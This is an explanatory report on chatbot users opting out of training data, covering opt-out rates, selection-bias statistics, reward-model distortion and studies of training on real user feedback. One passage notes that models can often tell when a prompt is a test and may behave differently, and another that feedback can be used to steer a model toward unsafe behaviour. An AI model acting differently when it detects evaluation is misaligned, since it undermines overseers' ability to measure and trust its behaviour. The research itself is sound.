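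In May 2021 the government launched a plan to gather patients' records from family doctors into a central database, and campaigners urged people to opt out before a June deadline. At the end of May the NHS national data opt-out rate was 2.77%, according to Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*. About 1.34 million people opted out within a month, which took the rate to 4.97%, and it reached 5.39% by November. On 31 May 2026 it was 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Refusals of AI training might follow the same pattern, jumping after each scandal or change of terms and changing little in between.

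Understanding Patient Data also asked 1,279 British adults whether they had opted out, and 27% thought they had, almost five times the official rate. Most of that 27% were probably mistaken. The survey covered the whole UK and the official rate covers only England, but this difference can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

The 14% who told Kwesi's team that they had refused training may have made the same mistake. If they over-reported opting out by as much as NHS patients did, the true figure would be about 3%. An opt-out rate between 3% and 15% seems plausible for a setting in a menu, but nobody has checked that guess against a company's records. Anthropic's rate could be considerably higher, because its pop-up showed the switch to every existing user who wanted to continue.

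### An experiment on how many people share, and which people

A company that wants to learn from its users should care about who is in the data as well as how many people are. Lin and Strulov-Shlain studied both in early 2022 with 5,028 American Facebook users. They asked each participant how much money they would want for sharing five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the study's own survey.

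Participants first answered "yes" or "no" to each price on a list. They then typed the exact amount they wanted, or said that they would not share at any price. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told each participant that there was a 2% chance that one of their answers would be carried out. A computer would draw an offer between $0 and $95, and if it was at least as high as the participant's price, the participant would hand over the data and receive that amount. Participants might sell for less than the data was worth to them if they named too low a price, or miss a good offer if they named too high a price.

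The researchers randomly varied two features of the list. They preselected "yes" for some people (opt-out), "no" for others (opt-in), and nothing for the rest. Some people saw prices from $0 to $50, and others saw prices from $50 to $100. Neither feature restricted what anyone could ask for.

Both features changed how much people asked for their data. Opt-in raised the average asking price by about 22% compared with opt-out, and preselecting nothing raised it by about 12%. The low price list reduced asking prices by 37% compared with the high one. People share when the offer meets their price, so lower asking prices mean more data for the same money. But the low list also led more people to refuse to sell at any price, with refusals making up 21.2% of answers, against 15.5% under the high list. Only 3.7% of people would not sell any of the five kinds of data, while almost a third would not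 sell their list of friends.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected different kinds of people. Participants who asked for less money tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and to click on more Facebook ads. The same groups were more easily swayed by the design of the list. A design that maximises sharing can therefore make the sample less representative by bringing in even more of the people who were already most willing to share.

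But the default did not cause this pattern. The correlation between a person's average asking price and the effect of the default was −0.04, compared with −0.46 for the effect of the price list. The default had about the same proportional effect on people with low and high asking prices, while the low price list had its greatest effect on people who already asked for little. Chatbot companies use defaults and rarely offer users a price, so the experiment gives less reason to blame opt-out rules for skewed data than its headline result might suggest.

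The researchers also simulated what data a company would collect at every price from $25 to $90. They measured volume as the share of participants who would sell, and bias as how much the sellers differed from all participants in traits such as age, income and education. The opt-out default with the low price list always produced the most data. At many prices, another design produced a more representative sample, and switching to it removed a median of 4.76% of the bias for each 1% of volume lost. This advantage was greatest when few people shared their data, and it shrank as the sample grew to include nearly everyone.

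Whether that switch is worthwhile depends on what the company values. Let *x* be the number of times more that a 1% change in volume matters to the value of the data than a 1% change in bias. In the experiment, a 1% higher price increased volume by 0.78% and reduced bias by 1.38%, taking the median of each. Under the researchers' model, the company should choose the less biased design if:

*x* × (1 − 0.78) − 1.38 < 4.76

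This holds when *x* is below about 28, so a company would prefer the design that collects the most data only if it cared far more about volume than about bias. The formula includes the two price effects because a company that buys less data also saves money. But chatbot companies generally pay users nothing for permission to train. Without that saving, the condition becomes *x* < 4.76, and the case for giving up volume is much weaker.

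Lin and Strulov-Shlain present their study as a demonstration of the mechanism and warn that the exact numbers will not carry over to other settings. Still, the simulation suggests that an opt-out rule that keeps nearly all users should produce a fairly representative mix of people, while an opt-in rule that attracts few volunteers would need much more careful design. The simulation does not cover the mix of conversations, so a dataset with the right proportion of 50-year-olds could still lack their questions about divorce.

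### What is known about people who refuse

No AI company has described the users who turn training off. Studies in other fields have found few consistent patterns, except that women tend to be more reluctant than men to share their data. In June 2021, 5.53% of women and girls in England had opted out of sharing their health records, compared with 4.41% of men and boys. Women also asked for more money than men for their Facebook data.

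The pattern by age is less consistent. Among the Facebook users, who were all between 18 and 64, older people valued their data more. In the NHS figures, the opt-out rate peaked at 6.37% among people in their thirties, and was 5.48% among those in their seventies and 2.77% among those aged 90 or over.

Richer and better-educated Facebook users wanted more for their data, but Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between opt-outs and how deprived an area was. Opt-out rates did vary widely by place, from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. In the experiments on health surveys, Johnson and colleagues could not predict who would agree from age, sex, education, internet experience or US residence, though their samples were small enough to miss modest differences.

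Asking people whether they have opted out is an unreliable way to learn who does. In the British survey, women reported fewer opt-outs than men, but official records show the reverse. People who said they had opted out were more likely than the average respondent to use the NHS app (83% against 74%) and to trust the NHS to protect their data (64% against 52%). Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects informed caution and a wish for control more than blanket opposition. That may be right, but most of the people who said they had opted out probably hadn't, so the result mainly describes people who believe they have. A survey of chatbot users could also count people who wrongly believe they have opted out.

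People may also protect sensitive information without changing the training setting. Among the emotional-support users who read about deleting individual conversations, 46% said they had done so, more than three times the share who had used the training opt-out. In the British survey of weekly chatbot users, 13% of those who used chatbots in their free time said they always edited out sensitive information, and another 37% said they never entered any. Companies therefore lose some of the most private material from people who have never opted out. Deleting a chat is a less certain protection, because the company may already have copied it into a training set.

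### People whose chats the rules exclude

Other conversations stay out of training by default, whatever the individual user wants. OpenAI, for example, leaves out business accounts unless the organisation opts in. If Ruth's veterinary practice bought a business account, the questions she asked there about sick dogs would normally stay out of training, but the question about warfarin she typed into her personal account could still be included.

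Of the 906 weekly chatbot users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed, 601 used chatbots for work. Some of them will have used personal accounts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of their work use the business exclusion covers.

Opting out also depends on age and location. Several companies bar minors or don't train on their chats by default, and Meta gives people in the EU and UK, but not the US, a right to object to training on their data.

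Rules that exclude business accounts and the API may well keep out more conversations than individual opt-outs do, but companies publish neither number. If a few percent of consumers opt out, most topics will still appear in other people's chats, whereas excluding business accounts and the API can remove most examples of a whole kind of work, such as hospital discharge letters or customers' questions to a bank's chatbot.

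## How missing users change what a model learns

Opt-outs leave the developer with less data. They also skew that data if the people who opt out ask for different things from other users or prefer different answers. This error, which arises when the people in a dataset differ from those missing from it, is called *selection bias*.

### How large the error can be

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users' chats are about medicine, but can look only at chats from people who allow training. The error is:

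bias = (share missing) × (average among those present − average among those missing)

In an invented example, 20% of a chatbot's chats belong to people who have opted out of training. Medical questions make up 9% of those chats and 4% of the rest, perhaps because illness is a good reason to want privacy. The true share across all chats is 5%, but the developer sees 4%, a bias of 0.20 × (4 − 9), or −1 percentage point.

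One point sounds trivial, but the people who left wrote 180,000 of the 500,000 medical chats, so the developer has lost 36% of them.

The 20% opt-out rate in this example is deliberately high. At a more realistic 5%, the bias falls to a quarter of a point. Small differences between groups in opt-out rates matter even less. If half of a chatbot's users were women, and women and men each opted out of training at the rate they opted out of sharing health records in England, women would still make up 49.7% of the people in the data.

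The formula gives more cause for concern about the exclusion of business accounts, because both terms could be large at once.

### Why more chats do not fix it

Collecting more data normally makes an estimate more accurate because random errors cancel out. Selection bias doesn't cancel. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in an average is always the product of three terms:

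error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the whole population in the dataset. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much the trait varies across the population. For a yes-or-no trait with a true share *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation across the whole population between having the trait and being in the dataset is *ρ*, which is zero if the trait has nothing to do with who is in the dataset. The formula is exact, assuming only that the recorded values are correct.

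In the invented case, *f* is 0.8, so the middle term is 0.5, and *σ* is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. An error of −0.01 therefore means that *ρ* is about −0.092, which most researchers would call a weak correlation.

The effect of this bias can be measured by comparing the data with a random sample of *n* chats from all users, whose average squared error is *σ*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the squared bias, 0.01², gives *n* = 0.0475 / 0.0001 = 475. The developer's 8 million chats therefore estimate the medical share no better than 475 chats drawn at random. The total number of chats doesn't appear in the calculation, so 800 million chats with the same bias would be no better. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for machine learning in general.

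Large datasets also make the error harder to suspect. If the developer treated its 8 million chats as a random sample, it would report a medical share of 4% with a margin of error of about 0.014 percentage points, but the true share would be one percentage point away. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster so. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, is only as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

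The figure of 475 applies only to a single average, and the other chats are still useful for training. The developer has 320,000 medical chats to learn from, while a random sample of 475 would contain about 24. Biased data can also track change. *Big data, big problems* (2021) defended a large COVID-19 survey against a critique based on Meng's formula, noting that the survey was meant to detect trends such as a sudden rise in symptoms. A chatbot developer would likewise notice if medical questions doubled, as long as the mix of people opting out stayed about the same.

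A pollster cannot work out *ρ* from the survey alone, because it includes only people who answered. But a chatbot company already holds the chats of people who refuse training, at least for a while, so if its privacy terms allowed, it could count their topics without training on them and measure the bias directly. No company appears to have published such a count.

### When missing users reverse a preference

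Missing users can also change which answers a model learns to give. Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two replies, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

The constant *e* is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of people choose A, the best-fitting gap, *r*(A) − *r*(B), is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

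Suppose reply A reassures a worried patient and reply B lists the risks. Among the 80% of users who allow training, 55% prefer A. Among the 20% who have opted out, 20% prefer A. Support for A among all users is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%, so a small majority prefers B. A reward model trained only on the judgements of users who allow training scores A 0.20 points above B. If it were trained on everyone's judgements, it would score A 0.08 points below B.

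Reinforcement learning can magnify this difference. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, and a number, *β*, sets the strength of that penalty. In the standard version of the method, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by *e* raised to the power of the score gap divided by *β*. If *β* is 0.1 and the chatbot started out writing both replies equally often, it will end up writing A 88% of the time, compared with 31% if the data had included everyone's judgements. The seven-point error in the data therefore changes how often the chatbot writes A by 57 points. In real training, one skewed comparison may have little influence, because a reward model learns from many prompts at once.

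Opt-outs can reverse a majority preference only when the split is fairly close. If 5% of users are missing and more than 52.6% of those present prefer A to B, then A has a majority among all users even if every missing user prefers B. If 20% are missing, the threshold rises to 62.5%. So at realistic opt-out rates, opt-outs may distort the measured strength of a clear preference but won't reverse it.

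Missing feedback from users who stay may leave a larger gap in the data than opt-outs do. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers a developer that treats copying a reply as a sign of satisfaction. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they seldom copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained on copying without correcting for this difference would undervalue good conversation, even if nobody had opted out.

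Full participation does not guarantee a good result for minorities either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American teenagers on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. The reward model receives the question and the replies but not the family's income, so it cannot learn that the right answer depends on income.

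Recruiting more low-income students would help only if they had been underrepresented among customers. If they really are a small minority of users, the majority will still outvote them in a perfectly representative sample. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this kind of training ranks each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule does not account for how much each person stands to gain or lose. They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range indicates disagreement, but this works only for disagreement among the people whose judgements are in the data.

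### Evidence that the choice of people matters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built the best-known early test, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in late 2023 from 8,011 conversations. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each participant chose a topic, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models are now obsolete, but the design lets researchers examine how the models' ranking would have changed with different participants.

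The models' rankings changed a good deal depending on where participants lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, one version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied by subject matter. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial issues but poorly when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues also found that random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

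The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, the population tended to be less satisfied with a model chosen by 100 men than with one chosen by 100 representative people. A model chosen by 100 white people appeared to satisfy the population slightly better on average, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when they compared it with three others, so no group could have chosen a model that suited everyone.

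A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), has since found that preferences between models differ most by age. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs of anonymous models from a set of 28. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and in the oldest group in both countries, so a strong enough model can win with almost any sample. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

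These two studies only ranked existing models, while *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used ratings to train them. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently, which is the most direct evidence that the choice of raters affects a model's behavior.

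None of these studies compared people who allow training with people who refuse it. Their results make it likely that a chatbot would change noticeably if training left out most older users, or most users in one region. There is much less reason to expect a noticeable change from a 5% opt-out rate spread fairly evenly across ages and places.

### What happened when people could refuse web tracking

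Online travel sales provide evidence from real refusals. When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, websites had to ask people before tracking them. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that tracked shoppers across travel websites, predicted who would buy and showed adverts to those who seemed unlikely to. It compares the change in European countries with the change over the same period in countries the law didn't cover.

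The number of cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser, fell by about 12.5%. But the remaining users became easier to follow, and the share whom the company saw repeatedly rose by 8%. Advertisers gradually bid more for them, which offset part of the lost revenue. The company's predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse, and the researchers expected them to improve in the long run.

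Aridor and colleagues offer two explanations. Occasional visitors may trust a site less and refuse more often, which leaves its regular customers. Or many of the people who refused may previously have protected their privacy by deleting cookies. Each deletion made the same person look like a new visitor, so the old data contained many shoppers who seemed to visit once and never return. When these people opted out, the false visitors disappeared from the data too. They think the rise in advertisers' bids fits the second explanation better, because advertisers could now connect more purchases to the adverts that led to them.

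Some chatbot users delete conversations or leave out sensitive details, and a chat missing its key facts is a poor training example. If those users trusted an opt-out, they might speak freely and keep their chats out of the training data, leaving the developer with fewer chats but more complete ones. This is speculative, since many users doubt that opt-outs work.

The travel company is an imperfect comparison because a chatbot company continues to answer people who refuse training. Shoppers who refused tracking no longer saw the travel company's adverts, so it didn't matter whether its predictions suited them. If a chatbot company tests its model only on chats from users who allow training, its test results can improve while its answers get worse for users who refuse.

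### Whether developers can correct the bias

Developers can choose which chats to train on, give more weight to some of them, and hire people to write and judge replies. These methods can remove a lot of selection bias, but each requires knowing something about what is missing.

Reweighting works well when the developer can see the trait that separates those who stay from those who leave. Suppose that age is the only such trait, and that everyone has the same number of chats:

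| Age group | Share of users | Medical share of chats | Opt-out rate | Weight for each remaining chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 2% | 10% | 1.11 |
| 50 and over | 50% | 8% | 30% | 1.43 |

The medical share is 4.6% in the raw data because older users left at a higher rate. Weighting each group's data by one divided by the fraction of the group that stayed brings the estimate back to the true 5%.

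Now suppose that people with chronic illnesses refuse more often than healthy people of the same age, and that the developer doesn't know who is ill. The extra weight for users over 50 then goes to a group healthier than the one it represents. The estimate stays too low, and dividing users into narrower age groups won't correct it. Meng shows that weighting often reduces the error but is very unlikely to make a large, self-selected dataset as good as a random sample. Uneven weights increase the error if they don't weaken the underlying correlation. The usual check can miss the remaining selection bias because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, the standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample leaves it out.

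A company probably knows each user's country, language, account type and frequency of use, and could reweight by all of them. It is less likely to know users' religion, income or health. Even Petrova and colleagues, who asked participants about themselves and weighted the results to match census figures, adjusted only for age, ethnicity and politics. A census is also the wrong target for a developer that wants to represent its own users, who may differ from the public.

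The developer could instead correct the mix of topics. In the original example, counting every medical chat 1.25 times would bring the medical share up to about 5%, but it would add no new content. If the people who left were asking about HIV or schizophrenia, repeating other people's questions about back pain will not teach the model to answer questions about those conditions.

Hired annotators can add new content, and they are most useful where a question has a correct answer. One pharmacist can teach a model that combining warfarin and ibuprofen is dangerous, no matter what share of users asked about it or opted out. Annotators are less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of, because a healthy person paid to invent a patient's question tends to write the obvious one. Kirk and colleagues also warn that paid crowdworkers may have different incentives from the wider population.

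Even a varied group of annotators cannot show a developer what they want if the replies they choose between are all alike. For example, a religious person choosing between four secular messages of condolence cannot show that they wanted a religious one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Within every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred answers that stressed traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, and nearly all leaned secular and towards self-expression.

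When Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, asked a single model to write four replies representing "diverse values", the share of sets that included at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Training on these more varied sets also taught models people's differing preferences better than training on replies from 21 separate models. A developer that worries about missing users should therefore also check whether the replies it trains on leave out some kinds of answers, which it can do without anyone's private chats.

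### Whether malicious users opt out more

Selection bias would matter especially for safety if people who misuse chatbots were more likely to opt out of having their conversations used for training. A developer might then train its safety classifiers mostly on clumsy or impulsive misuse, with too few examples of careful misuse.

People who misuse AI models may be more likely to opt out of training, since a fraudster wants to leave little behind, but nobody appears to have tested this. A well-informed criminal would also gain little from opting out, because the company's safety systems can still scan the chat, and might prefer a stolen account or an open model run on their own computer. A careless criminal may never open the settings menu. Some companies can still train on flagged chats after an opt-out, which would limit the loss of misuse examples, but only for misuse that their systems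 already detect.

Even if malicious users are more likely to opt out of training, opting out would be very weak evidence that any individual is malicious. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and half of malicious users opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. The developer would lose half of the malicious users from its training data, yet 99% of the people who opted out would be harmless. A company could test the hypothesis by comparing how often its safety systems flag accounts with training on and accounts with training off. It would also need people to review a sample of unflagged chats from both groups, because automatic systems are most likely to miss the careful misuse at issue.

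## What real conversations add to alignment

User conversations include questions and failures that paid annotators and writers of safety tests would not have thought of, although the data excludes conversations from people who opted out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that real conversations are useful for safety work. When Anthropic changed its default in 2025, it told users that their chats would strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three weaknesses of invented test prompts. Nobody can write a prompt for every kind of failure. People tend to write prompts about failures they have already seen, so the results are a poor measure of how often each failure occurs in ordinary use. Models can also often tell when a prompt is a test, and may behave differently when they do.

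A developer could act on all of these reasons by studying conversations without training on them, so the two uses need separate evidence.

### What users reveal

Most public research on this subject uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants explicitly agreed to have their de-identified chats published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. Most public evidence that conversations are useful for training therefore comes from opt-in data.

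Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort WildChat users' messages by type. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% returned to an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail. A further 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages returned to an earlier request with feedback. A test of single questions would miss whatever goes wrong in these long exchanges.

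How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Jin's team counted 36% of messages, excluding opening ones, as retries with feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that only 17% of WildChat follow-ups were negative about the previous reply and 1% were positive, while 82% expressed no clear opinion. A message such as "Make it shorter", for example, could be a complaint or just the next step in the work.

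Conversations also show how much users' preferences differ. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% seemed to prefer answers a beginner could follow. An annotator who compares two replies to an isolated question can't tell which kind of user asked it.

### How a follow-up becomes a training signal

Ruth's objection to the advice about ibuprofen is more useful than a thumbs-down because it identifies the mistake. The main method that Jin and colleagues tested would use it as follows:

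1. A language model labels each follow-up as a new request, a retry with feedback, a retry without feedback, or praise. Ruth's objection counts as a retry with feedback.
2. The chatbot receives her question again, together with its first answer and her objection, and rewrites the answer. The new version opens with the bleeding risk.
3. A reward model scores both answers. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, the developer discards it.
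4. Otherwise, the developer stores the two answers as a pair, with the rewrite marked as the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on thousands of such pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate round of reinforcement learning. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − log(*p*(B) / *p*₀(B))])

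Here A is the rewrite and B is the original answer. The chatbot's current probability of writing an answer is *p*, and its probability before training was *p*₀. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, *p* equals *p*₀, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to B. As in reinforcement learning, *β* limits how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point.

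Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. They show the chatbot the user's follow-up in advance and measure how likely it would then have been to write each word of its original answer:

signal for a word = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose the chatbot had a 20% chance of writing "fine" at that point in its answer to Ruth, but only a 1% chance once her objection is added to its input. The signal is log(0.01 / 0.20), or about −3.0, so training makes "fine" less likely in similar answers. Words whose probability barely changes get a signal near zero. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", and the second message produced almost no signal about the email.

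Neither method checks with a pharmacist whether Ruth's correction is right. If she had misread the email, the chatbot could learn her mistake, unless a reward model or the chatbot's own knowledge prevented it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### What training on follow-ups achieved

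*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early dataset of this kind, with 20,281 pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, which appeared in about 13% of them. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to match. The original reply served as the worse one. Because some users wanted harmful content, the researchers also instructed GPT-4 to keep its replies safe.

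The WildFeedback paper compares its dataset with UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback. For the comparison, GPT-4 wrote two replies to each of 20,000 prompts and chose the better one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges replies against those of a reference model, Microsoft's small Phi 3 model scored 24.3% before training, 34.9% after training on WildFeedback and 32.5% after training on UltraFeedback. Most of the gain therefore did not require user feedback. Alibaba's Qwen 2 scored slightly higher after training on UltraFeedback (40.6%) than on WildFeedback (39.4%).

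WildFeedback had a clearer advantage on conversations where real users had been dissatisfied. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also received a summary of what the user had wanted.

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, ran a more informative set of comparisons a year later. They trained a small Llama 3.1 model in two ways. The first was the rewriting method described above. For the second, they summarised each user's preferences from past chats, generated 64 replies to a request, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for that user. As baselines without the personal information, they repeated the rewriting method using only the user's request, and the second method using the same reward model without the summary.

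For their main test, they held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model judged which reply the user would probably prefer, the trained model's or ChatGPT's original. The table shows the trained model's win rates alongside scores on two general tests.

| Training | Held-back chats | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
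| Rewrites with the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the user summary | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the user summary | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting improved the win rate on held-back chats by 19.5 percentage points. The model gained 13.8 of those points without seeing any follow-ups, and the follow-ups added the other 5.7. On the general tests, the follow-ups added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Real users' requests were evidently good training material, and their reactions helped mainly with predicting what the same users would want later.

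Ten people also compared replies and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This supports the overall gain but doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because no one compared the trained models with the baselines.

Filtering mattered a great deal, since without it rewriting improved results on the held-back chats by only 2.5 points. A model trained on chats from 1,268 people also did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from only ten. Peng and colleagues found the same benefit from having more users when they trained reward models on equal amounts of feedback. A company's models could therefore get worse if most users opted out of training, even if a few heavy users still supplied plenty of text.

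Jin and colleagues also reported better scientific and mathematical reasoning, with average accuracy on four tests rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. But they had no suitable real chats, so they simulated users who pointed out errors in solutions to maths problems. The result shows that brief corrections can be useful if they are right, but real users are less reliable than the simulated ones.

### Why the results differ

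In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion from similar data. They collected chats in which users had complained, then had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. The table gives the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better.

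| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies in random chats | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies that ignore the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. It hurt both on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests, and Vicuna finished below its starting score. With a second dataset, from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, using the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

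Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess what people have left unsaid. Guessing helps when a question is vague but can do harm when the request is already precise. For example, a model trained on many complaints about answers that lack detail may add three paragraphs when the user wanted one line.

Mistakes in identifying feedback may also have added noise. In conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, their automatic method found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

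Jin's results conflict less with Liu's than they seem to. Jin's team also found that follow-ups added very little on general tests, and their larger gain came from later chats with the same users. They discarded rewrites that scored badly, whereas Liu's team trained on theirs without a comparable filter. Jin's team also taught the model to prefer one reply to another, which worked better in their experiments than imitating the preferred reply.

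Another explanation is that the tests undervalue feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two models to improve the faulty answers, both with and without feedback explaining how to fix the error. A separate model checked whether the error was gone.

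| Model | Planted errors fixed without feedback | Planted errors fixed with feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | Real complaints resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback clearly helped, yet a judge comparing the two versions often preferred the one written without it. When only the version with feedback had resolved a real complaint, the judge chose that version in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge tended to reward that. The judge was also worse at judging problems that a similar model couldn't solve alone. These weaknesses could explain some of Liu's disappointing scores, since both of Liu's tests used GPT-4 as the judge.

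The evidence from planted errors is strong because the right answer is known. The evidence from real complaints is weaker because a reply counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The automatic check also agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance on real chats. The experiment revised answers without training any model on them, so it doesn't establish that a trained model would make fewer such errors with other users.

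Many complaints also shouldn't change the answers other users get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That feedback helps this person, but a model that learned from it might start giving everyone vegan recipes. An automatic filter classified only 48% of the real feedback they extracted as applicable to everyone who asked the same question.

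In 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from the WildFeedback collection. Their method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3 to 51.9 and produced small gains on tests of instruction-following, technical problems, creative writing and knowledge. When they used randomly chosen chats instead, the gains mostly shrank and the score on technical problems fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got worse at technical problems.

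Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the chats halved its AlpacaEval score, to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older models, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Chat logs are therefore a poor source of answers to imitate, even when they contain good evidence of what was wrong with the replies.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Evaluation avoids many of these problems because the developer doesn't need to treat the user's reaction as correct. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests a new model on de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The company cuts off each conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.

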